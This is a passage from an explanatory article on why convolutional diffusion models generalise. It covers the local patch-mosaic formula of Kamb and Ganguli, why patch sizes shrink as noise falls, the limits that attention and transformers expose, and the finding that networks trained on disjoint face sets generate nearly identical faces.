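The sum runs over every patch of the right size, from any position in any training picture. The weights have the same form as before, but they now use the distance between each training patch and the noisy patch around the pixel. Each limit changes what the process can generate.

| Limits on the network | What each pixel's surroundings are compared with | Pictures it can generate |
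|---|---|---|
| None | Whole training pictures | Copies |
| Equivariance only | Whole training pictures, shifted in every way | Shifted copies |
| Locality only | Training patches from the same position | Mosaics of patches kept in place |
| Both | Training patches from any position | Mosaics of patches moved anywhere |

Suppose the training set consists of one black picture and one white one, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. A model without limits can produce only those two pictures. A model with both limits can produce any black and white picture in which each pixel matches the majority of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, as do a huge number of other pictures. In general, each pixel of a finished picture equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles the patch around that pixel.

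Real convolutional networks also pad the edges of a picture with zeros, which gives the network rough information about position near an edge. Kamb and Ganguli included this in their formula. They then gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures one by one. They tested a ResNet and a U-Net, both convolutional, on small pictures of digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 objects and CelebA faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.89 and 0.96 in every case, although predicting the U-Net's faces required the version of the formula in which patches stay in place. The U-Net can take in the whole picture at once, and eyes and mouths are always in similar positions in these photographs.

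The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula predicted the same trousers from the same noise. Late in generation, each patch was less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation could not take the number of legs into account.

The patch size did not come from the recipe. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure it in the trained networks, where it shrank steadily as the noise was removed. The ResNet's architecture allows patches of up to 17 by 17 pixels, so the architecture alone does not explain why the network used much smaller ones. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the images lead networks to work locally.

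*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) offers a reason why the patches shrink. The formula copies a training picture when a noisy patch contains enough information to identify the picture it came from, and otherwise produces new pictures. For 50,000 training pictures, the threshold is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A patch of a given size contains more information as the noise falls, so patches have to become smaller to stay below the threshold. The measured patch sizes closely follow this limit.

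Their result also suggests why the amount of data needed is manageable. If the power of the waves in natural images fell exactly with the square of their frequency, the number of training pictures the formula needs to avoid copying would not have to grow exponentially with picture size. In real photographs the power falls slightly faster, and the number needed grows like e to the power of L^ε, where L is the picture's width in pixels and ε is about 0.1 to 0.3. For an arbitrary collection of pictures, the exponent could be as large as the number of pixels, L².

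### Where attention changes the result

Attention lets distant parts of a picture affect each other, which breaks the locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula on a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula without limits. In the most common type of result, the formula gave a jumble of patches, while the network produced a recognisable object with a similar layout and colours.

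Hunt and colleagues found that the local formula works better early in training. It predicted the pictures generated by U-Nets with attention and by diffusion transformers with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. Transformers have no built-in convolutions, so their local behaviour supports the view that locality comes partly from the images. The theory does not cover what the networks learn later, including how to assemble whole objects.

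*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* argues that any local method must fail during a narrow stage of generation, and locates that stage in experiments with handwritten digits. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch formula to models that generate discrete symbols. The extended formula explains new pictures less well when the training set is small and either the patches are large or there are many possible symbols.

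### The same pictures from separate training sets

If a network's new pictures come from general properties of the data, the particular training pictures should hardly matter. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They split a collection of face photographs into two sets with no pictures in common, trained a U-Net on each set, and had both networks generate pictures from the same starting noise.

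With up to 100 training pictures each, the two networks produced near-copies of pictures in their own sets. With 1,000, their outputs were still close to training pictures but had distorted regions. With 100,000, both networks generated nearly the same faces, which did not resemble any picture in either set.

This agreement is stronger evidence against memorisation than a small generalisation gap, because two networks that had stored different pictures could not agree so closely. It does not prove that the networks learned the true distribution of faces, since both could make the same error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take the quality of the generated pictures as a sign that any shared error is modest.

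They explain the agreement by how the networks remove noise. For each picture, a network in effect keeps ripples that follow the outlines of objects and fill smooth areas, and suppresses other patterns. On artificial images for which such ripples are known to be nearly the best choice, the networks performed almost as well as possible. They still kept some of the ripples on images for which other patterns would have been better, so this tendency must come partly from the recipe.

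Similar pictures can also arise in other ways, however. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) confirmed the ripples in convolutional networks but did not find them in transformers. Hunt and colleagues repeated the experiment with U-Nets, transformers and their own formula, and all six pictures made from the same noise were very similar early in training. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) also describes near-identical pictures from networks with different architectures and training procedures.

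Agreement between architectures also has limits. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) made small changes to the standard U-Net and got very different new images, many of them unrealistic. They conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the inductive bias of its architecture closely matches the data.

### What made these systems solvable

The addition table is small enough to list in full, and it has an exact symmetry. Adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the answer unchanged, even when the numbers wrap around the circle. Waves are the natural way to describe this symmetry, as they were for the months of the year in language models. Morwani and colleagues proved similar results for combining rearrangements of a few objects, a task that also has exact symmetry. Photographs have only approximate symmetries. For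 example, moving a cat to the left in a photograph doesn't change what it is, but few photographs show cats upside down.

Training a diffusion model adds random noise to the pictures, so any noisy picture could in principle occur, and the loss has exactly one best answer for each. Theorists can write down that answer, then work out how it changes under the constraints of a convolutional network, without following the training steps. A classifier's training loss has no single best answer, so they would first have to establish which of the many functions that fit the data gradient descent reaches.

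Larger models are also harder to analyse. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one circuit for one task, and they point out that larger models combine many more circuits. Simon and colleagues treat solvable cases as a source of intuition, much as physicists use the hydrogen atom.

The convolutions in ResNet-50 are local and equivariant, the two properties that Kamb and Ganguli used. But these properties do not determine a classifier's answers, because many local functions can fit the same labels.
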